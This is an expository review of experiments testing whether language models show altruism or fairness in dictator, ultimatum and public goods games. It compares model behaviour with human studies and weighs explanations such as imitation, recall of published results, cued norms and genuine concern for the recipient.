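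Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, sets out a plan for running this game on a language model. Hua's reasoning is that a model has no self-image to protect, so if self-image is what makes people avoid the information, a model should have no such reason to avoid it. The plan has three main conditions:

- The model sees everyone's payoffs before it chooses.
- The recipient's payoffs are hidden, and the model can reveal them for free.
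- All the payoffs go to the model itself, so looking has no moral significance.

Within each condition, the model gets one of several instructions about how to choose, such as maximizing its own payoff, following widely accepted norms of fairness, or assuming that outside observers will judge the decision. None of the instructions mentions whether to look. Hua plans 40 runs for each combination of condition and instruction, and another 40 if the differences reach 10 percentage points or the pattern is unclear. The results will count as moral wiggle room only if the model looks less often when another person is affected than when it gets all the money, and also chooses selfishly more often when information is hidden than when it is visible. The registry entry, which Hua last updated on April 30, 2026, lists the study as in development and gives no results.

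Hua predicts that the model will not look less often when another person is affected. Even if that proves right, it will be weak evidence of altruism, because training may have taught the model to gather whatever information is available before answering. The condition where the model gets all the money doesn't rule this out, because the hidden numbers there affect the model's own total, so even a selfish player would want to see them. It would help to add a condition in which the hidden numbers affect nobody, and to charge $1 for looking. A model that pays to see the recipient's payoff but not an irrelevant number is treating that payoff as a reason to look, while one that pays for both is just being thorough.

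Hua's design also checks for recall by asking the model, after it chooses, to estimate how often people in an earlier study looked. An accurate estimate would suggest that the model can recall the published results and could be imitating them. Researchers could then change the amounts, the number of options and how the information is revealed until the task no longer resembled the original.

### Adding a chance to take

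Someone who would rather give $2 than nothing should still give $2 if a new rule also lets her take a dollar from the other player. List tested this with undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5 to divide between them. Each dictator played only one version.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
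|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, after both players had earned their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding one option in List's experiment halved the share of dictators who gave. In an earlier experiment, Nicholas Bardsley let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and willingness to give fell there as well. Theories in which people care only about who ends up with what, including those based on inequality aversion, can't easily explain why a generous dictator would stop giving, though they can explain why one who was giving nothing would start taking.

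List's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the norm changes with the available options. Giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do in the ordinary game, but it looks like restraint when the dictator can also take from the other player.

Selfishness doesn't fully explain the results either. In the last version, both players had earned their money by sorting and handling mail for a charity for half an hour. Two-thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took, although they could have taken the other player's $5. They seem to have respected the other player's earnings without feeling any duty to add to them.

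OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of this effect but overestimated how generous people are. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) had it predict how people would behave in dictator games with and without an option to take. GPT-4 predicted that adding the option would lower the share of people giving something from 77.4% to 55.5%, and the share giving exactly half from 23.6% to 8.5%. These are forecasts about people rather than GPT-4's own gifts, but they affect how to interpret the game when a model plays it. List's and Bardsley's results had been in print for well over a decade, so a model that gives less when it could take may only be reproducing them.

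To test a model's own giving, a researcher could tell it that both players hold $50, give it another $50, and ask how much to transfer, as a whole number between 0 and 50. A second version would allow −10 to 50, so the model could also take up to $10. If the model gave less in the second version, that would favour recall, a cued norm or a simulated character over a disposition to care about others. No change would be harder to interpret, because a model that cares about the recipient and a model that always says "half" would both give the same amount in each version. To tell those two apart, the researcher would have to change the payoffs, for example by multiplying the amount transferred.

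Unlike people, a model may never take a stranger's money, because post-training discourages models from harming anyone and taking looks like harm. The option to take money could still affect how much the model gives, by making a gift of zero look respectable. Researchers should therefore measure how much the model gives when it doesn't take, rather than how often it takes.

### Measuring the norm before the behaviour

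We can explain any result after the fact by saying that the norm changed, which makes the explanation suspect. Krupka and Weber dealt with this problem in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* by measuring the norm in one group of people and using it to predict what another group would do.

Researchers compared two games with the same possible final payoffs. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and can give any amount to a recipient who has nothing. In the "bully" game, both start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. To end with $8 and leave the recipient $2, the dictator gives $2 in the standard game but takes $3 in the bully game.

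To measure the norm, Krupka and Weber had 199 people read about one of these games and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The raters weren't asked for their own opinions. They earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in the room, so each of them had to work out what everyone else would consider appropriate. With the scale running from −1 to 1, the average ratings included these:

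| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking lowers the rated social appropriateness of in-between splits the most. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that dictators in the bully game would split evenly more often, and that those who didn't would more often take everything. Another 106 people then played one of the two games for real money, dividing the bills between two envelopes out of sight in a hallway. Excluding the few who gave more than half, 17% split evenly in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Of those who left the recipient with less than half, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game.

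Krupka and Weber then fitted a simple formula to the choices,

u = βπ + γN,

where π is the dictator's own payoff in dollars and N is the appropriateness rating. Their estimates were 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. In the standard game, keeping everything scores 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07, a little above the 4.90 for an even split. In the bully game, keeping everything drops to 4.89 and the even split rises to 5.01. The order flips although nobody's payoff has changed. The ratio 2γ/β puts a price on the norm: people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

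The same method accounts for much of what happened in other games. Raters thought that keeping all the money in List's ordinary game was very inappropriate (−0.75), but much less so when the dictator could also have taken a dollar from the recipient (−0.26). In an exit game by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, dictators could leave with the full $10, and average giving fell by about half. Raters scored leaving at −0.07 and staying to keep the $10 at about −0.8, although the recipient got nothing either way. However, the amount people would give up to follow the norm varied between games. It was only $2.67 in List's $5 game, where weights estimated from $10 games predict more fairness than people showed.

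Researchers still disagree about what γ measures. Between giving nothing and giving half, the ratings rise with the recipient's payoff, so an altruist who has never thought about norms would also seem to be following them. The comparison between the standard and bully games is better evidence because the payoffs are the same in both. It shows that norms affect people's choices, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

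Researchers could run the whole procedure on a model. In one set of conversations, they would ask the model to rate every action as most people would. In separate conversations, the model would play the games. They would then fit the formula, with an extra term equal to δ times the recipient's payoff, to choices from games where payoffs and ratings vary independently. If δ is close to zero and the ratings predict the gifts, that favours a cued norm. If δ stays well above zero in games not used to fit the formula, the recipient's payoff is affecting the model's choices in addition to the norm.

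If a language model has no use for money, β may be close to zero, and dividing by it gives the norm an absurdly high dollar value that can't be compared with people's. A second problem is that when the same model supplies both the ratings and the gifts, they may agree only because both come from the same pattern in its training text. Using ratings from people avoids this second problem, and the choice of raters doesn't seem to matter much. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties and found that their norms were much the same. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses this procedure to study what people consider appropriate when a model divides money for them.

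### Batson's easy escape

Psychologists studied the question using distress rather than money. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and a person can end that feeling by helping or by walking away. In 1981, Daniel Batson and colleagues at the University of Kansas reasoned that someone who helps only to relieve her own distress will leave if leaving is easy, while someone who wants the other person's suffering to stop will help even then.

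The 44 participants, all women, watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was a recording, and Elaine was acting. After the second of ten rounds, Elaine explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her unusually afraid of shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the participant would take her place. Half of the participants had agreed to watch only two rounds, so they could leave if they refused. The others would have to watch the remaining eight. To vary empathy, the researchers had also shown each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the participant's or very different.

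Among participants who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64% traded places with her when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only 18% did so when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82% helped when leaving was hard and 91% when it was easy. With 11 people in each group, the last two figures differ by one person. The 18% shows that the easy exit was tempting, yet most participants who felt close to Elaine chose to help instead of leaving.

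The main criticism is that leaving the room doesn't stop a participant from thinking about Elaine. A participant who feels for her will know that the shocks are continuing, may expect to feel guilty about it, and might trade places to avoid that guilt. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by telling some participants that they would soon forget what they had heard about a person in need. Those who felt empathy still tended to help, which counts against the guilt explanation as long as they believed this.

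A version for models might give the model ten incident reports to summarize, all about the same warehouse worker. In the second report, the worker asks for someone to take over a dreaded task, which the model can do by accepting twenty extra pages of tedious data entry. In the easy version the job ends there, and in the hard version eight more reports follow. The model has to decide whether to help before it reads those eight, because otherwise any extra help in the hard version could be a response to the additional descriptions of suffering. It's also doubtful that data entry is a burden to a model. The researcher should first check whether the model avoids such work when nobody benefits from it, since help that is no burden can't separate the motives.

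In one respect, the experiment works better on models than on people. Unless a developer has added some form of memory, a model carries nothing from one conversation into the next, so its escape is complete when the job ends. A model that helps when it could simply finish isn't sparing itself guilt afterwards, though it may be portraying a person who would be.

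## How much models give, compared with people

Johnson and Obradovich, in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, reported one of the first dictator games played by language models. They ran it in December 2022 on four OpenAI models of increasing ability: text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI has since retired all four, but the experiment is still useful because it examined whether a model that gives something away would otherwise have kept it, which most later studies don't do.

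### An early test with tokens

The stakes were tokens, the units of text by which OpenAI charges for the use of its models. Before letting the models share any, Johnson and Obradovich gave them a task that involved nobody else. They asked each model how many tokens it would accept from a given range (the accept condition) or how many it would refuse (the refuse condition). A model that maximizes its own tokens should accept the maximum and refuse none. A model that tends to print the largest number in its prompt would also accept the maximum, but it would refuse the maximum too, so using both conditions keeps that tendency from being mistaken for self-interest.

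text-babbage-001 behaved much like that. The regressions that Johnson and Obradovich fitted imply that, at the smallest stakes, it took the maximum about 40% of the time in the accept condition and less than 1% of the time in the refuse condition. text-curie-001 leaned the other way, with about 2% and 34%. Only text-davinci-003 did well in both, at about 74% and 96%, and it did better still as the stakes rose. Across all trials it took the maximum 92% of the time.

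In the dictator games that followed, the models could share tokens with another language model, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. text-davinci-003 gave a median of 29.8%, close to the 28% that people give on average. It gave other models between 32.2% and 35.6% on average, but only 22.4% to the experimenter and 23.7% to the charity.

The three weaker models mostly gave almost nothing or almost everything. When the recipient was another model, text-babbage-001 gave about 21% on average, which is not far from the human figure. But that average combines mostly very small and very large gifts.

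The differences between recipients are harder to explain than the overall level. Engel's pooled results show people giving more to recipients who seem deserving, so a model repeating the research literature should have favoured the charity. If text-davinci-003 had an other-regarding disposition, it might have given the charity less because a charity has little use for tokens, but this wouldn't explain why the experimenter, who does have a use for them, received the least. A cued norm could also produce the pattern, if "another player like you" suggests splitting more strongly than "the experimenter", who presumably owned the tokens to begin with. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

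### Whether a model has anything to lose

Behavioural altruism requires that giving leave the giver worse off, and it isn't obvious that losing tokens does this to a language model. Suppose text-davinci-003 keeps 100 tokens and somebody spends them on running it. The model then processes another 100 tokens of text for a user, with the same parameters as before and no memory of the game. The user gets an answer and OpenAI gets paid, but it is hard to say how the model benefits.

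The accept and refuse tasks partly answer whether a model gives up something it wants when it shares tokens. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, not from how it feels to have it. By that standard, text-davinci-003 preferred more tokens to fewer, because it took all of them 92% of the time when nobody else was involved. When it gave 30% of them away, it gave up something it otherwise chose to keep.

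That reply works only if the two sets of choices come from the same source. A model could answer "all of them" in the solitary task because almost any character would say so, and "30" in the sharing task because a reasonably decent character would. Its answers would then show what those characters want. Whether the model loses anything by sharing matters less for a disposition than for altruism. Researchers can test whether its choices depend on what happens to the recipient even if it has nothing to lose.

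Johnson and Obradovich later chose a more cautious title for their paper. The preprint's full title refers to altruism "in an artificially intelligent agent", but the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 is called *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*. The new title is safer because it describes text rather than an agent's behaviour. However, "simulate" can suggest that the model has no real altruism, and the experiment can't show that either.

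In checks added to the published version, Johnson and Obradovich got similar results when they repeated the experiments, reworded the prompts, changed the model's settings, changed the currency and tried GPT-4, a later and much stronger model. Telling the model to ignore past research on the dictator and ultimatum games made little difference, but telling it to focus on the needs of particular participants changed the results noticeably.

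The unchanged answers count somewhat against recall, but not decisively, because we would expect them both from a model that never relied on the research and from one that can't stop relying on it when asked. The effect of mentioning needs is more interesting because it shows that attention to the people in the game can change how much a model gives. However, an instruction to consider someone's needs is also a strong cue to be generous. A better test would change the recipient's needs without telling the model to care about them.

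Most later experiments use imaginary money, so the fairest comparison is with people who also play for imaginary money. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,195 people decided how to split £1. Some played for real money, some had a one-in-ten chance of being paid, and the rest only imagined the money. An earlier conference abstract, *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, reports that average giving did not differ significantly between the three groups. But hypothetical choices varied less and clustered more around the even split, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They found the same clustering when they repeated the experiment with 308 people and £5.

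Part of the difference between models and people may therefore come from the imaginary money. A model whose answers bunch at half resembles unpaid people more than paid ones. But paid and unpaid people give similar amounts on average, so imaginary money can't easily explain why a model gives $46 when people give $28. Older evidence is mixed. *Imagine being a nice guy* (Bühren and Kundt, 2015) describes experiments in which real money made people more selfish and one in which it made them slightly more generous.

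### Why a match with people is weak evidence

It is tempting to see a human-like average as a sign of human-like concern. A short calculation shows why it is a poor one.

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an untested model keeps everything it can, a 60% chance that it imitates what people do and a 20% chance that it has an other-regarding disposition. We then run the dictator game, and its average gift is within five percentage points of 28%. A model that keeps everything would produce this result, say, 1% of the time. An imitator might do so 40% of the time, since it could copy either people's average gift or the rule of splitting evenly. Suppose a model with the disposition would also do so 40% of the time.

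Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result and then rescales so that the total is one:

| Possibility | Before | Chance of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 20% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.6% |
| Imitates people | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 74.5% |
| Other-regarding disposition | 20% | 40% | 0.080 | 24.8% |

The probability of a disposition has risen from 20% to about 25%, and only because the result nearly rules out a model that keeps everything. Imitation is still three times as likely as a disposition.

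Even this calculation favours the disposition too much. A model that cares about a stranger has no particular reason to give 28%, because the amount depends on how much it cares. The human average also reflects that a large minority give nothing and that people want money for themselves. If a model with the disposition had only a 10% chance of landing so close to the human figure, the probability of the disposition would fall from 20% to about 8%. The probabilities are invented, but matching the human average favours imitation whenever imitation makes a match more likely than the disposition does.

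Bin Tareaf is an example of a match between models and people that means little. In a public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so a contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People usually contribute about half of their points at first and around 15% by the tenth round, as they find that others are contributing less.

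Eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed within ten percentage points of what people did in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven of the eleven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in both rounds.

Giving half is a focal point, an answer that stands out whatever its consequences. A model that always gives half will match people when the human average is near half, but not when people change how much they give in response to what has happened. An ordinary dictator game ends after one choice, so researchers have no later rounds in which to see this difference.

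### Newer models and the even split

Most of the later models did not match the human average. The eight models Einwiller and colleagues tested mostly split the money evenly, and those that did otherwise usually gave more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which favoured itself more often than the others.

Besides rewording the task, Einwiller and colleagues changed the system prompt, the amount and the unit, with eight versions of each. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect on most models, but the longer ones that developers write for their own chatbots sometimes had a large effect. The system prompts for DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini considerably more generous, while Claude's did not change the results much.

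A system prompt describes what sort of assistant a model should be but doesn't change the recipient's payoff. If the prompt changes how much the model gives, the change is easiest to explain by a simulated character or an assistant habit. A model with an other-regarding disposition might also respond to instructions about its conduct, but it would need some reason to give the recipient's interests more weight.

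Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so a model that decided by what the recipient would receive should have treated them alike. Bin Tareaf found a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

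DeepSeek's V3 and Claude 3 Haiku were much steadier, staying close to an even split across nearly all the changes that Einwiller and colleagues made. This answers the objection that their sharing is too unstable to reflect a disposition, but a model that had learned only to say "half" would be just as stable. None of the changes altered how much a dollar given away was worth to the recipient.

Averages also hide differences in how the answers are spread. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) ran 10,000 trials on each of ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1. Each trial gave the model a random persona, with details such as age, gender, income and occupation, plus one of 16 personality types. The recipient was a friend, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a stranger the dictator would never meet. In some trials, the dictator could also take money.

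Most models' gifts clustered at zero and at half. People's gifts cluster there too, but people also choose many amounts in between. The models kept giving the same two amounts even when different personas should have led to different decisions. The personas' traits also had inconsistent effects. Higher household income made Llama and Gemma models give more and Phi-3 and Qwen models give less. GPT-4o did not follow the human pattern for any of the demographic traits that Ma compared.

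Some of these models also had trouble working out the payoffs. Ma analysed only the trials in which a model got both players' payoffs right. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4o in about the same share, and Qwen 2.5 7B in only 5%. When a model is asked only for a number, researchers can't exclude gifts based on such errors.

Einwiller and colleagues found that most models rarely kept everything when given an ordinary assistant prompt, whereas in Ma's study many models given a random human persona gave nothing in a large share of trials. The difference fits the simulated-character explanation, because the default assistant is kinder than many of the people a model can portray. The comparison is rough, however, because the two studies used different prompts and Ma's version sometimes allowed taking, which also reduces giving among people.

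### Larger sums and the threat of rejection

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models with much larger sums. They took their design from a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where low wages allowed the researchers to offer very large stakes. The pots ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the pot grew, people offered a smaller share of it in the ultimatum game.

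Polachek and colleagues added a pot of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version, and ran each combination 150 times. Comparing the two games helps separate generosity from caution, since only the ultimatum proposer risks rejection. This is why people usually give less as dictators.

| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Gave a smaller share as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
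| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except with the largest pot |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in the 2011 experiment | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models marked "No" failed to recognise the strategic difference between the games, but the prompts could also explain the result. Both prompts tell the model to answer as if it were human and point out that it would earn the most money by offering as little as possible. The ultimatum prompt argues this at much greater length, explaining twice why a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A model that follows this advice could therefore offer less in the ultimatum game without misunderstanding either game.

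The prompt's wording makes the low figures hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator, but it had just read that a proposer "should offer the minimum possible amount". It may have been selfish, obedient, or playing the kind of person the instructions seemed to describe. GPT-5.1's high offers are more informative because they went against the argument in the prompt.

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced its ultimatum offers as the pot grew. Most of the other models' offers rose and fell. In Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share of larger amounts. In *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!*, a study of more than 1,300 people in Japan, Mitani and Hanaki (2025) found that the size of the stake was the main influence on donations even when the money was hypothetical, so imaginary money doesn't by itself explain why models respond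 to stakes differently from people.

A model with a fixed sharing norm would give the same fraction of any pot. So would a model that maximises ln(S − x) + w ln(x), where S is the pot, x is the gift and w is the weight on the recipient, because the best gift is always S × w / (1 + w). A model that imitates people should give a smaller fraction as the pot grows. Offers that rise and fall without a pattern fit none of these predictions and suggest that particular numbers in the prompt affect the answer, apart from the amounts they represent.

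In half of the trials, Polachek and colleagues also told the models that they already had 493 rupees. This lowered the ultimatum offers of nine of the ten models, although it had made no significant difference to people's offers. The result is hard to reconcile with an other-regarding disposition, which should lead a chooser who already has money to give more. Suppose the chooser above has a weight of 0.39 and a pot of 2,000 rupees. With no other money, she gives 28% of the pot. If she already has 493 rupees and the recipient has nothing else, her best gift is (2,000 + 493) × 0.39 / 1.39, or about 700 rupees, which is 35% of the pot.

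Reasoning before answering may make models less generous. Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning across six economic games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, and found that the reasoning models consistently cooperated less. This would fit the idea that models first follow a sharing norm, then override it when they calculate. But newer models aren't always less generous, as GPT-5.1's offers show. The most recent models in all these comparisons came out in 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so we can't tell from these figures what the leading models of late 2026 would give.

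### Giving more than half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, ran the ultimatum game on six models with pots from $10 to $10,000. GPT-5 mini offered an average of 7.5% of the pot, close to the optimal offer under standard theory. The highest average offers came from Mistral 7B (62.3%) and Llama 3.2 3B (67.9%). In experiments with people, proposers offer a little over 40% on average and most often choose half.

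The risk of rejection can't justify the size of the models' offers, though many of their written explanations mention it. In one, Mistral recommends keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig asked each model for the smallest share it would accept. Mistral's answers averaged 47%, and Llama 3.3 70B's averaged only 10%. When Llama 3.3 70B played on its own behalf against another AI, its high offers gave up about 96% of what it could have earned from a responder with its own standards.

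Some of the excess may come from models mixing up the amount to keep and the amount to distribute, which they had to enter in separate fields. Araujo and Uhlig discarded replies in which the two amounts didn't add up to the pot, but this wouldn't catch a model that swapped them. Mistral's explanation about keeping $1 shows that at least some of these offers weren't mix-ups. The dictator games also suggest that the generosity can be real, since some models in Einwiller and colleagues' study gave away most of the money even though nobody could reject the split.

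The recipient mattered too. Araujo and Uhlig found that, on average, DeepSeek's model, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral offered more to a person than to another AI. Gemma 3, Google's open model, offered about 24 percentage points less to a person. These results differ from those for text-davinci-003, which favoured other models over the experimenter. Who plays the proposer can matter even more. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of a $10 pot when playing for itself, but about 20% when advising a person.

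Giving more than half is evidence against the simplest imitation account, that models give what people give. Few people in these experiments give away more than half, so a model that reproduced their choices would rarely do so, and its average would certainly not be 60% or more. Recall of published results doesn't explain such an average either, because the research literature reports none that high. A focal point at half would explain why models give half, but not why they give more.

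The imitation account can be revised to accommodate high offers. Models learn from text about sharing, and people praise generosity in writing more than they practise it. A model might also be portraying someone much kinder than the average participant, or post-training might have rewarded deference to others, which then carried over to sharing games. Araujo and Uhlig favour an explanation of this last kind, suggesting that training on human feedback overcorrects towards politeness. None of these revisions predicted how high the offers would be or which models would make them.

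These results give some support to the idea that models have an other-regarding disposition, though less than it may seem. In the earlier calculation, suppose that imitating typical people had a 2% chance of producing an average gift above 60%, and a disposition had a 20% chance. Such a gift would multiply the odds of a disposition over that kind of imitation by ten. But if simulating a saint or an overly polite assistant also had a 20% chance of producing it, the result wouldn't help distinguish a disposition from either of those.

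The usual answer, an even split of the $100, now looks less like concern for the recipient. If a model has no use for money, keeping $50 benefits nobody, and a chooser who cared only about the stranger would give away the full amount. A model that keeps half must be giving some weight to the "you" in the prompt, perhaps because it is portraying a person who could use the money, or because it is following a rule that both players should get the same. This is one reason to find the cued norm more plausible for models that split evenly than for those that give nearly everything away.

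### What models expect people to give

A model that imitates people can only copy them as its training represents them, and that representation may be wrong. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Valerio Capraro, Roberto Di Paolo and Veronica Pizziol collected the instructions for 108 dictator games that other researchers had run with people in 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to GPT-4 and asked it to imagine 1,000 people from the country where the game was run and estimate how many would make each choice.

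For the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% on average. They had actually given 30.6%. Its estimate was too high in 74 of the 94 games. For 41 of them, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full range of choices:

| | Gave nothing | Gave half | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | 34.7% | 25.9% | 8.5% |
| What GPT-4 predicted | 22.3% | 15.7% | 21.6% |

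GPT-4 placed all three peaks correctly but greatly overestimated how many people give everything. It also underestimated how many split evenly, which is surprising because models often choose that split themselves.

In six further games, people could give everything or nothing, and the games differed only in the verb that described the choice. Only 5% of people chose the generous option when it was called "boosting" the other player, while 29% did so when the selfish option was called "stealing". GPT-4 predicted 36.8% and 55% for these two games. It correctly predicted that people would be most generous when the selfish option was called stealing, but did not predict the unusually low figure for "boost". Capraro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's overestimates could come from the training text, or from post-training that favoured an agreeable view of human nature.

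Given these forecasts, imitation could explain gifts well above 28%. A model that predicts people give 42% on average would give about 42% by imitating them, not far from the $46.40 that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the forecasts don't explain the spread of the answers. A model that drew each gift from GPT-4's predicted distribution would keep everything in more than a fifth of its games and give everything away in another fifth, whereas most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested repeatedly gave half. A predicted average of 42% also wouldn't lead a model to offer 60% or 90%.

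So the usual answer looks more like the choice of one particular player than a random draw from the range of choices a model forecasts for people. That player could be a fair-minded character, an assistant that avoids objectionable answers or a system that gives real weight to the recipient. This inference needs a direct check, because it compares GPT-4's forecasts with the gifts of other models. Researchers could give one model the same instructions many times, asking it in some conversations to forecast what 1,000 people would do and in others to play. If its gifts were spread out like its forecasts, imitation of ordinary people would be a good explanation. If it forecast a wide range of choices and still gave half every time, the next step would be to change what half is worth to the recipient.

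## What happens when the payoffs or the wording change

The transfer multiplier, m, changes what half is worth to the recipient. If a player sends x out of $100, the stranger gets mx.

### The multiplier test

A player who treats half as a focal point sends $50 whatever the multiplier m is. A player who wants equal payoffs sends an amount x such that 100 − x = mx, so she sends 100/(1 + m), which falls as m rises. An altruist who cares about the total benefit sends more as m rises. If she cares only about the total, she sends everything when m is above 1 and nothing when it is below 1.

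But an altruist with logarithmic utility (Cobb-Douglas preferences) also sends $50 at every multiplier m above zero. One way to distinguish her from someone who sends $50 out of habit is to say that the stranger already has some money, perhaps $60. She then maximizes ln(100 − x) + ln(60 + mx), so her best gift depends on m.

| Player | Stranger has $0, m = ¼ | Stranger has $0, m = 4 | Stranger has $60, m = 1 | Stranger has $60, m = 4 |
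|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of giving half | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Equalises payoffs | $80 | $20 | $20 | $8 |
| Maximizes the total | $0 | $100 | Any amount | $100 |
| Cobb-Douglas altruist | $50 | $50 | $20 | $42.50 |

People respond to the multiplier in different ways, so there is no single human response for a model to match. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes a 2002 experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller with multipliers from one-third to four. About 23% of dictators kept everything, 14% equalised the payoffs, and 6% gave only when the recipient would get more than the gift cost. The remaining 57% fell in between, and Andreoni and Miller had to fit a more flexible formula to their choices.

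Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 tended to give away half its money, and they took this as a sign of fairness. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with a multiplier on donations. They concluded that GPT-3.5 was choosing a focal point, and that GPT-4o's decisions fitted altruism better than inequality aversion.

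The GPT-4o result is important because a habit of saying "half" can't produce it, but it falls short of showing an other-regarding disposition. Charities often announce that a sponsor will double or triple every donation because they expect donors to give more in response. A model could have learned that pattern as a cued norm, with the multiplier as the cue. Small multipliers are a better test, since charities rarely tell donors that only a quarter of their gift will arrive.

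*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports how language models played dictator games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In these games the dictator picks one of two fixed allocations, often choosing between a larger total and a more equal split. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model leaned towards the larger total, while Llama 3 70B looked more selfish. The models' choices differed from those of the original participants, even though the published study was almost certainly in their training data. This is evidence against recall, at least in the simple form where a model repeats the published results.

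*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results for the same model. GPT-4o cooperated too much in strategic games and responded only weakly to incentives, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing its payoff. A player with no use for money might well ignore its own payoff while still responding to the recipient's, but in those games it would look similar to a player that largely ignores both.

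### Consistent choices, and what they are about

If a model has a stable preference over outcomes, its choices should not contradict each other. Changing only the multiplier gives few chances to catch a contradiction, because almost every outcome available with a low multiplier is worse for someone than one available with a high multiplier. The experimenter also has to change how much kept money is worth.

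Suppose a player divides 100 points between herself and a stranger. In one round, each point is worth $2 to her if she keeps it and $1 to the stranger if she gives it away. She gives 90 points, leaving herself $20 and the stranger $90. In another round the values are reversed, and she gives only 10 points, leaving herself $90 and the stranger $20. In each round, she could have produced the other round's outcome with 65 points and used the remaining 35 to make somebody better off, so no fixed ranking of outcomes can explain both choices.

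Economists score such contradictions with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. The score here is 0.65, and a player who never contradicts herself scores 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the shortfall from 1 as a penalty in training. This might make a model very consistent without making it care about anyone.

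In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 rounds of this kind and repeated the set 100 times. The model's average score was 0.997 when it divided points between itself and another person, compared with 0.967 for people doing the same task. Random choices would almost always have produced contradictions. The model also responded strongly to the exchange rate between its own points and the other person's, giving more when each point given meant giving up fewer of its own.

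That sounds like a considered concern for the recipient. But Chen and colleagues ran the same task with three other pairs of goods, and fitted a formula to each. For the social version it was

U = [αs<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)o<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

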